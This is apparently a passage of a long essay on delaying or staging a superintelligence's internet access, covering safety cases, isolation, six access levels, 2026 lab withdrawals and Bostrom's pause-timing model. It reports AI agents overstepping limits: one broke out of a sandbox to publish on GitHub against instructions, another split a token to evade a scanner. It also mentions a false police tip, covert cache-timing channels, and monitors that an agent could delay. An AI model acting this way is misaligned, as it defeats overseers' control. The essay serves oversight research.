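Under OpenAI's principles, once the case is complete, another member of staff writes a dissent, pointing out any weaknesses and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists these leaders as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

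All three judges work for the company whose project they judge, and the research leaders responsible for a run may also be among its reviewers. OpenAI tries to correct for this by counting responsibility for safety in their performance reviews. It would also open the documents to internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to check them. OpenAI said in November that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but this wording doesn't commit the company to either.

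Korbak and two colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed independent auditors with access like that of employees. One of the three, Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. They feared that their dismissal would make other staff afraid to raise concerns. Such fear would directly damage a safety case, because the dissent it includes is useful only if the person writing it feels free to object. The three had an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but this concern does not depend on whether the company dismissed them fairly.

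On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
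- If a model did reason about subversion, developers could detect the reasoning.

The last claim supports the two before it. If a model can conceal its reasoning, one would expect no subversion in tests and internal use whether it is treacherous or safe.

The assessors are not fully independent. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The blogger thinks the assessors are good, but that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

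A harder problem is that the judges may not understand the system. The blogger considers OpenAI's September list worth adopting but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He also worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", presumably the habit of listing known dangers and treating the list as complete. A reviewer can check whether a team has dealt with each item on a list, but judging a superintelligence would also require some idea of what the list had left out.

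Other AI systems could help the reviewers. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). With this help, people could search a safety case more thoroughly for weaknesses, but their judgement would then depend on AI systems that need safety cases themselves. Those systems might also share the flaws of the system under review if they were trained similarly.

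### Whether isolation holds in the meantime

A system can be tested before connection only if it stays isolated throughout the test, and in 2026 isolation failed more than once with systems that are not considered superintelligent.

Even a flawless barrier might not be enough. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers creating advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak. He concludes that a perfectly sealed system is either impossible or pointless. A system that nobody observes might as well not exist, but if people do observe it, they receive information from it, including any useful answers, and that information affects what they do.

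The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has long made a similar argument. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, concedes that isolation is easy if usefulness does not matter. Developers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. But people build such a system to cure cancer or invent new technology, and it can't do either unless they let it affect the world.

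In the page's example, Alice is the only person allowed to talk to the AI. To build something that no human could have designed, she has to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, so the AI can act in the physical world through her. It does not need to charm or trick her into releasing it, although Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI probably could. He once played an AI in a private chat with someone who had bet $20 that he could not persuade them to let him out, and he won. That one bet shows that a human gatekeeper can give in to a human persuader, but not how often gatekeepers would.

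Chalmers's dilemma is strongest when people must act on answers that they cannot check. Suppose instead that the isolated system may output only mathematical proofs, and that a simple program rejects any that contain an error. People could then learn which theorems are true without trusting the system. It would still have some influence, for instance by choosing which proofs to give, but much less than it has through Alice. Many arrangements between the concrete and Alice are useful without being perfectly sealed.

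During the delay, developers need evidence about whether they control the system, not a cure for cancer. They can limit themselves to tests whose results they would never build or install. This greatly weakens the "pointless" half of the dilemma. The system still has a channel to the outside world through the testers, because they have to read its output, and what they read will affect whether they connect it.

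Imperfect isolation can still lower the risk. In the earlier example of a plan with four obstacles, isolation cut the chance of success from 48% to 0.8%. But if a more skilled system could make each route past an obstacle work 95% of the time rather than 30%, it would succeed 81% of the time in isolation and almost always when connected, so isolation would hardly help. Isolation is therefore much more valuable if people would often refuse a superintelligence than if it could nearly always get its way through Alice. Evidence from current models cannot settle which is true, because no one knows how much more persuasive or inventive a superintelligence would be.

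In its November post, OpenAI calls training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach for now, but it does not claim that its isolation is perfect. It says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. It uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. Teams of its strongest models also keep trying to reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

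If a barrier has three layers that each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail once in 1,000 times. If there is also a 5% chance that the system finds a single way to defeat all of them, such as persuading the person who supervises them, the chance that all three fail rises to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high. Adding a fourth layer would make almost no difference unless it closed the shared weakness. OpenAI's attack teams can find shared weaknesses that its current models can find. A superintelligence could find others, and the developers would have to decide whether to build it before they had an equally capable attacker to test the barrier.

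### When delay becomes a ban

If the developers insist on proof and nobody ever produces it, the system stays offline permanently, and the delay becomes a ban that its supporters may not have intended. A statistical standard of at most one disaster a century could have the same effect, since nobody could collect enough realistic test runs. A safety case avoids this only if its judges accept some chance of disaster.

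Yampolskiy argues that people can hope at best for "safer AI", never completely safe AI, and that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Hunt and Yampolskiy say that people can have only probabilistic confidence in their ability to explain, predict and verify advanced AI. They consider this unacceptable when so much is at stake, and say companies should have to prove their products safe. Since they also believe that no such proof exists, the pause they call for could last indefinitely.

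A ban on connection would not satisfy Yampolskiy and Hunt. Yampolskiy regards isolation and similar limits as temporary measures at best, so in his view a superintelligence would be too dangerous even offline. He and Hunt say they would support OpenAI if it stopped developing more powerful models and used all its computing power to align AI systems of limited capability. They are in effect arguing for a ban on building superintelligence, and the proposal to delay connection was meant to be an alternative to such a ban.

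Hunt and Yampolskiy's demand for certainty is hard to apply consistently. Nobody can prove that an ordinary power station or vaccine will never contribute to a catastrophe. They would presumably answer that the loss from superintelligence is vastly greater, and they do ask readers to count the billions of years of human history that might follow. But a ban also carries some small chance of an enormous loss, because people might face a disaster that a superintelligence could have prevented. If any chance of losing the future is unacceptable, the ban is unacceptable too. A more careful version of their view would compare the two chances. That comparison might well favor the ban, but the argument would then have to rest on estimates of the risks, not on the lack of proof that superintelligence is safe.

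Advocates of gradual deployment reject the demand for certainty. OpenAI took its experience with the long-running model as support for iterative deployment, in which developers release a system in steps and learn from its failures. Isolated tests had not found the model's failures, so on this view a developer who waits for complete assurance may be waiting for evidence that only use can provide. OpenAI accepts that it must slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. But the conditions it set in August for resuming paused work were validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment, which is far less than proof.

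David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks that solving problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act autonomously. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he proposes running AI laboratories more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with backup systems that stop one human error from causing a disaster. This is stricter than OpenAI's practice but much less strict than Yampolskiy's standard, since regulators license nuclear power stations without proof that no accident can happen.

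OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to a series of conditional delays. InfoCom reports that they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, and want limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. OpenAI's leaders accept that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding, so at some thresholds the evidence might never be good enough. The system would have to stop at that threshold, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

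## Connecting in stages

Staged deployment is a middle option between keeping a system offline and giving it the whole internet. Developers would widen its access a little at a time and check its behaviour before each step. Isolated tests leave out much of what a system will meet once it is connected, and limited access could expose it to some of that. Staging also replaces one decision that may be irreversible with several smaller ones, and developers might be able to reverse the early ones.

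### Six levels of access

A developer could use six levels of internet access: none, an offline copy of the web, read-only access to live pages, full use of a few approved sites, monitored action on any site, and open access.

At the first level, the system has only what it learned in training and whatever files and programs its developers load. Developers can study its abilities, watch what it does when something blocks its task, and test the barrier around it. 蕃新聞's *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests its barrier. The company built an isolated replica of its research systems and had models attack it, giving them the source code, the settings and a list of possible weak points. In some tests, it assumed that an agent had already taken over the host computer and checked whether the surrounding network would still contain it. The barrier should survive attacks like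 these before developers add even a stored copy of the web.

An offline copy of the web gives the system recent knowledge and practice at browsing. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT customers recommends offline web search for research on stable topics. Offline search is a poor fit for work that needs real-time information or evidence good enough for an audit. The copy's great advantage for developers is that they can plant traps in it, such as a fake payment page or a server with a known flaw, and count how often the system misuses them without harming anyone. They should want a very low count over thousands of varied traps, including runs in which the system believed the sites were real. The count would mean little without those runs, because some models have behaved differently when they thought a situation was unreal.

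Read-only access to live pages gives the system current information, but each request for a page can also carry data out. If the system can put 2,000 characters of its own choosing into each address, one request can carry about 1,500 bytes, and 1,000 requests a day can carry 1.5 megabytes. A password would fit in one request, but a one-terabyte model file would take more than 1,800 years to send at that rate. At 62 requests a second, the peak rate of the agent that attacked Perplexity, the same file would take about four months. Developers at this level should therefore limit the rate of requests, or let the system follow only existing links so that it cannot compose its own addresses.

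Neither rule makes reading harmless, because opening a link on a badly built site may change something. But developers can compare every request the system makes with what its task required. Before they let the system fill in forms, they should be able to explain nearly all of its requests, and their monitors should catch test leaks planted by staff.

At the fourth level, the system can hold accounts, submit forms and make purchases, but only on sites whose owners have agreed to take part. The owners can keep backups, which make damage easier to repair. They can also keep their own records of what the system did, which the developers can use to check how many improper actions their monitor catches. If the owners find 20 improper actions and the monitor had flagged 15 of them, it catches about 75%. With so few cases, the true share could be roughly 53% to 89%, and the estimate will be too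 high if the owners and the monitor tend to overlook the same things. The developers should get a more reliable estimate before the system deals with people who haven't agreed to take part.

Letting the system act on any site under monitoring gives it most of the internet's usefulness. A monitor checks each consequential action before the system takes it and passes doubtful ones to a person. If the system takes a million actions a day and the monitor refers one in a thousand, people have to make 1,000 decisions a day, which is about 33 hours of work at two minutes each.

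Checking actions one at a time can also fail. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rebuilt it while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. A monitor at this level has to assess what a series of actions is leading to, even if each action looks acceptable.

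Open access removes the prior check on the system's actions, so developers can only watch and intervene. Before allowing it, they should want a long record in which people would have approved almost everything the system tried to do. The latest months of that record should count for little because misconduct in them may not have been found yet. Developers took 72 days to find the false police tip and longer to find some of the break-ins. A developer might also stay at the fifth level permanently if the sixth would add little besides speed.

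The order of the middle levels is debatable. Reading is a more limited permission than buying, but read-only access to the whole web exposes every server to the AI, including those with security flaws. Full use of ten approved sites exposes only those sites, whose owners have all prepared. A cautious developer might combine both restrictions and begin with read-only access to approved sites.

Under the proposal for delay, developers would keep a superintelligence at the second level until they had shown that they could control it. Advocates of stages would let it reach the third or fourth level to help developers show this. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers may test their control by giving the system a little live access.

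### Staged access before 2026

The best-known early case of staged release involved GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given and could not go online. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam, fake news and impersonations. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Brown University had already released their own model of the same size in August.

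OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest. Each step was permanent because nobody can recall a published model. The staged release let outsiders study weaker versions first and build tools to detect machine-written text, but nobody could have learned from it how a model behaves when connected to the internet.

That question came up two years later in *WebGPT* (2021), by Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained versions of GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2, to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. The models had live access both in training and in use. The paper discusses the danger that a model, if it could fill in forms, might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. The human demonstrators would not have taught it to do this, but reinforcement learning would probably strengthen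 the behavior if the model ever stumbled on it.

The WebGPT researchers judged the risk very low because their browser allowed only Bing searches and clicks on existing links, and because the model seemed far too weak to get round those limits. They added that the second reason would not hold as models became more capable, so the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with their capability, even during training. They also suggested that developers could use tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

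The worry about wikis in the WebGPT paper proved reasonable, since OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to a German wiki in 2026. The paper's advice about the burden of proof is less evident in OpenAI's later practice. OpenAI says it removed live internet access from frontier training in 2026, which implies that models much stronger than WebGPT had trained with it.

In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could send only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI said this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. The first plugins from other companies could do more. One from the software company Zapier could act in thousands of other applications, including email. In terms of the six levels, ChatGPT gained read-only access and the use of approved services in the same announcement.

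OpenAI did increase the number of users in stages. It gave browsing and plugins first to a small group from a waiting list, then to all paying subscribers in May. It switched browsing off in July because the feature sometimes displayed the full text of pages in ways OpenAI had not intended, and switched it back on in September. The suspension had more to do with publishers' rights than with control of the model.

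### The withdrawals of October 2026

Anthropic removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations on 9 October 2026. On the same day, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the conduct that led to the decision, including the false police tip and the commands run on a university's server. According to The Tribune, the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

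Anthropic has also changed how it trains Claude. It is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for bypassing limits on their tools, and it is extending alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. These measures address the model's tendencies, which a network cutoff does not change. The cutoff covers only evaluations. When it was announced, Anthropic was still reviewing transcripts from training and from its staff's use of agents.

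OpenAI announced its own policy two weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It now runs all reinforcement learning on frontier models, and most evaluations, without live internet access. The policy was already in place by 20 September, since the model that escaped that day did so from the offline environment.

According to the news agency IANS, OpenAI reasons that live internet access is useful for teaching a model to browse, but also gives a capable, misaligned agent chances to affect systems that OpenAI does not control. The company thinks that alignment research, monitoring, and the security of the internet's infrastructure are not yet good enough to accept this risk. OpenAI can work on the first two itself, but it cannot secure the infrastructure alone, because that depends partly on thousands of other organisations repairing their servers.

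OpenAI will keep the restriction until its safeguards have improved enough to "justify broader internet access", but it has not said how anyone would know that this condition had been met. Campbell points out that the company did not describe the improvements. Anthropic's word "reliable" is no more precise without a figure for how many unsafe actions the monitors may miss.

In the meantime, OpenAI's models practise on indexed and cached pages. They still need the practice because the company sells agents, such as Dots, that browse the web and use applications for their owners. OpenAI, quoted in Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, aims to let models work with web content "without risk of affecting external systems".

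Business Standard reports that OpenAI kept outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its attacking agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since repaired the flaws and tightened the network. According to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. Together, these findings suggest that the isolation depended heavily on the monitors. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI expects stronger models might discover unknown weaknesses.

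Released products still browse the live web. OpenAI justifies the difference by saying that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. This reasoning relies heavily on that training, which Anthropic considers insufficient by itself.

OpenAI's staff can also connect a model before its public release. IT之家 reports that during internal deployment, employees may give models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, live monitoring and protections in the surrounding software, particularly to stop models from sending out sensitive data. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. These stages depend more on who uses the model than on what it can reach, so a model may go from cached pages to something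 like the fifth level in a single step.

Neither policy appears to have changed since. OpenAI restated its policy on 18 November, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced restoring access.

OpenAI had already restored another kind of access in steps. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon reopened a more limited route for running code. OpenAI says it then considered each kind of work individually. This is a real example of staging, but it took place inside one company, with models its staff already knew well.

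### What limited use can reveal

The strongest evidence for connecting in stages comes from the long-running model whose failures OpenAI's tests had missed. In one case, staff had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in its isolated environment, found one, and published its result. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

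Staff had not thought to test for this, but they noticed it because the model had few users and was being monitored. OpenAI then found that the model tended to forget instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The low-severity category included a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

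The same case shows the limits of a stage with few users. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One of them, from Claude Opus 4.7, used the discovery. Nobody was harmed, because the model had leaked only a better way to train a small program. If it had leaked something dangerous, having few users would not have helped.

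A limited stage is best at exposing fairly common failures. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and would produce about three cases on average. If the developers went straight to a million runs a day, they could expect about 1,000 cases on the first day. The trial would have only a 0.3% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a million runs, which would happen about once a day in wide use.

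In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman's second reason for moving gradually is that people and institutions need time to see for themselves what the systems do, adapt the economy and pass regulations. If AI gained internet access in stages, website owners, banks and police forces would encounter a few clumsy agents before many skilled ones. They could use that time to repair flawed scripts and learn to recognise invented witnesses.

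Organizations could adapt between stages only if the stages were long enough. Services Australia took its Medicare portal offline 88 days after an agent hacked it, so stages a few weeks apart would have given it no time to learn anything. Some adaptation doesn't require a live connection. OpenAI's attacking agents worked inside the company's own systems, and the flaws they found led to repairs in the Linux kernel and several other widely used open-source programs.

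In defending gradual release, Altman wrote that the balance of its benefits and dangers could shift at some point, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. The arrival of a superintelligence is an obvious candidate for that point. His argument also concerned releasing a series of increasingly capable models, so it applies less well to one very capable model that is given new permissions in quick succession.

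### Whether a good record carries over

Each level of access makes new kinds of misconduct possible. If a system cannot submit forms at the third level, its record there is no evidence of whether it will submit false ones at the fourth. Developers can test for some of this misconduct by setting traps in an offline copy of the web, but real sites will offer opportunities that the developers did not think of. And if the system is waiting for more power before it acts on its own aims, we would expect it to behave well at every level but the last.

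A good record also applies only to the model that earned it. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, but clearing their successor for that reason would have been a mistake. The WebGPT paper similarly relied on its model's weakness, but acknowledged this and warned that the weakness would not last. A new model should therefore start again at an early stage, however well the previous one behaved. This makes staged connection slow for a company that releases several models a year.

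Whether to prefer stages or isolated testing depends on how much more the limited stage reveals and how much damage it permits. The earlier example of option value can be extended to include both. As before, 10% of systems are unsafe, a disaster costs 200, and a safe system yields 10 in the second period. But in the first period the developers now give the system limited live access, which yields 4 if it is safe. A share $h$ of unsafe systems cause the disaster during this trial. Of the rest, the trial catches a share $d$, and the others cause the disaster later. The value of this plan is

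$$0.9 \times (4 + 10) - 0.1\,\bigl[h + (1-h)(1-d)\bigr] \times 200 = 12.6 - 20\,\bigl[h + (1-h)(1-d)\bigr].$$

Suppose that isolated testing catches 60% of unsafe systems, which makes it worth 1, and that limited access would catch 80%. If $h$, the share of unsafe systems that can do their full harm during the trial, is only 5%, staging is worth 7.8 and is clearly better. If $h$ is 50%, staging is worth 0.6, and the developers should test in isolation. The two plans are equally good when $h$ is about 48%.

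For current models, $h$ seems to be low. The worst that any of them did with accidental or permitted access in 2026 harmed its victims but was very far from a disaster for civilisation. For a superintelligence, $h$ might be high even at the third level, because a system that could find an unknown flaw in almost any server would not need permission to submit forms, and the stage's limits would hold only if the system respected them. Advocates of stages would have to show that the early levels confine a superintelligence. They could use the same attack tests as the advocates of delay, and would face the same shortage of equally capable attackers.

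### Who decides on the next step

A company usually earns more from a system with more access, and its customers complain when it takes access away. This could bias the reviews even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose that a developer reviews an unsafe system every three months, that each review has a 10% chance of wrongly approving wider access, and that nobody ever reverses an approval. After two years, or eight reviews, the chance that the system has its access is

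$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%.$$

The real figure could be lower, because a good reason to refuse in January will often still hold in April. But a procedure in which only refusals are reconsidered will tend towards approval. Developers could correct for this by making each permission expire unless someone renews it based on new evidence.

The October withdrawals show that approvals are not always permanent. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause in frontier training hurt it competitively. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic says it may slow or hold back a release even when this costs it money. But neither company has yet shown that it would withdraw access from a successful product because of doubts about control.

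Some staff at the two companies fear their executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety, according to an Axios report relayed by Business Today. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a similar accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and that a culture favouring growth over safety is to blame.

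Even a well-intentioned developer may misjudge its own safeguards. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the monitors that OpenAI was using internally in July. According to 蕃新聞, some of those monitors checked an agent only when it handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay the check by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring, but METR's published results do not cover the improvements.

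The measure that triggers a review can also be hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI proposes to base its capability thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom reports that different laboratories' perplexity values are difficult to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges both problems. The values OpenAI has published also come from its own internal code, so nobody else can verify them. If models had to stop for review at these thresholds, a company could pass one without outsiders noticing.

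Conrad Stosz of Transluce, one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI signed up in November, has called for independent verification. The existing agreements fall short of that in some ways. Transluce is to examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI also concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. Goodfire will publish its findings, but according to ITPro the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.

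Better access would still leave outsiders with too much to read. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

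Verification is easier at the fourth level of access than at the fifth. At the fourth, the owners of the approved sites hold their own records, which an assessor could compare with the developer's account without the developer's help. At the fifth, the system's actions are spread across sites whose owners may not know that it visited them, and the developer may hold the only complete record. An assessor would therefore need guaranteed access to that record before the system moved to the fifth level, since the developer would have less reason to grant it afterwards.

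## What waiting costs and whether rivals would wait

Premise 5 is that the losses from waiting are smaller than the loss it avoids. Nobody has held back a superintelligence, so the only measured losses come from pauses in work on frontier models in 2026. Those pauses lasted days or weeks, while a superintelligence might have to stay offline for years.

### The price of the 2026 pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports a second, 11-day pause from 20 September to 1 October. Together the pauses lasted 25 days, or about 7% of a year.

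This is only a rough measure of lost progress. The August pause covered only some of the company's training, but other work stayed on hold after the pause ended. Many tasks involving Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at hacking, had to wait until staff could move them to more secure computers. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first. It says that meeting the new security standards has meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't say how much it spent.

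OpenAI reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, or about 17% of the total for both. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. A connected system would need at least as much monitoring as an isolated one, so a developer that stopped waiting would still need most of the computing power it uses for monitoring.

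Isolation also burdens developers, who have to build and refresh a stored copy of the web and may have to use their hardware less efficiently. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments exchanged information without a network connection or shared files, through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's cache. Developers could prevent this by giving each environment its own processor, but that would leave some processors idle.

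Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return. If the engineers were away for a month on average, the move took about 12 years of one engineer's work. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

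Both companies could evidently afford all this. But these costs are a poor guide to the cost of a delay of several years, during which a developer would have to keep paying for its computers while its most valuable system earned little or nothing.

### Medicine and cyber defence

The greater harm may fall on everyone else. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. At that rate, 18.6 million people would die during a 3.6-month pause, one of the lengths his paper recommends.

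Suppose a connected superintelligence could have saved everyone who died during the pause. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the pause would still save more lives than were lost by waiting if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.23 percentage points. Developers could probably achieve that if they learned anything useful about control during the pause. A ten-year pause would have to lower the chance by almost 8 points.

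If a drug is discovered six months later, patients get it six months later, even if trials and building factories then take five years. Delay does less harm only if some of the work can go on in the meantime. An isolated system could design drugs for people to test, for instance, but then people would be acting on answers they could not fully check, as Alice does.

Some work on defending against hackers can continue offline. During OpenAI's September pause, its attacking agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version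 until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

An isolated system can therefore find such flaws, and people can pass on the warning. It cannot check which servers still run the old version or help their owners repair them. With internet access, a superintelligence might do both far faster than people could, but it could also exploit the flaws. Live access has already created work for defenders, as OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

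### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to work out how long to wait. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where waiting may bring a better surgeon but the patient may die first. He rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison to Russian roulette. His analysis includes only the interests of people alive now, and he uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) without sharply distinguishing it from superintelligence.

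He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the only options are to launch it now or never, and launching kills everyone with probability $x$, launching increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If the system added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

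This is far from a recommendation to accept a 97% risk, because developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful one. Let $p_0$ be the risk today, and suppose it falls continuously at rate $r$. The best time to launch is then

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

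or immediately if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. Waiting another month is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk during that month outweighs the chance of dying in it. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

| Fall in risk per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
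| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme, and if it is very fast, the safety work is finished early.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting in the first years. It assumes that 1 in 40 people (2.5%) die each year from the start. The real figure, using Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.75%, because most people now alive are fairly young and their risk of dying rises later. The best launch date depends on the death rate around the time of launch. If that rate is 1% rather than 2.5%, an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 8.6 years instead of 8 months.

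Bostrom's case for a short pause rests more on a second model, in which safety work speeds up once the system exists because researchers can then study it in constrained conditions and use its abilities to help them. In one version, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. Bostrom also discounts future years by 3%, treats life after a successful launch as twice as good as life before it, and assumes some risk aversion.

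With an initial risk of 5%, the best pause in this version is 3.6 months. With 20% or 50% it is 1.3 years, and with 80% or more it is 6.3 years. These are the points at which the assumed progress slows. The model therefore shows that developers should wait while they are learning quickly, but the length of the pause comes from Bostrom's assumptions about how long the fast learning will last, which nobody has measured.

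A short pause also leaves a lot of risk. An initial risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months and to 10.5% after 1.3 years, the optimal time to launch in the model. Many people would refuse a 10% chance of extinction, and the optimal time depends on how much they expect to gain from launching.

This model is less sensitive to the death rate than the first. Bostrom also tries a version in which medicine cuts the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before launch. The best pause stays at 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20%, but rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a risk of 50%. Halving the discount rate as well lengthens these pauses to 5.1 and 14.9 years. He gives no probability for such a medical breakthrough.

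In another version, developers do not initially know how dangerous the system is and learn from tests. A system with a 20% risk of disaster fails each test 20% of the time. With the schedule of progress above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the later years is 10% rather than 5%, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can launch early when the results are good. Both versions assume that more dangerous systems fail more tests, which would not be true of a treacherous system.

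Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then be ready to pause before full deployment. Such a pause resembles a delay in connecting the system to the internet, and the burst of early progress in his model expresses premise 4 in numbers. But connection is only one part of deployment. If people could get many of the medical benefits from a system that was still offline, they would lose less by delaying the connection than his model implies, and the best delay would be longer.

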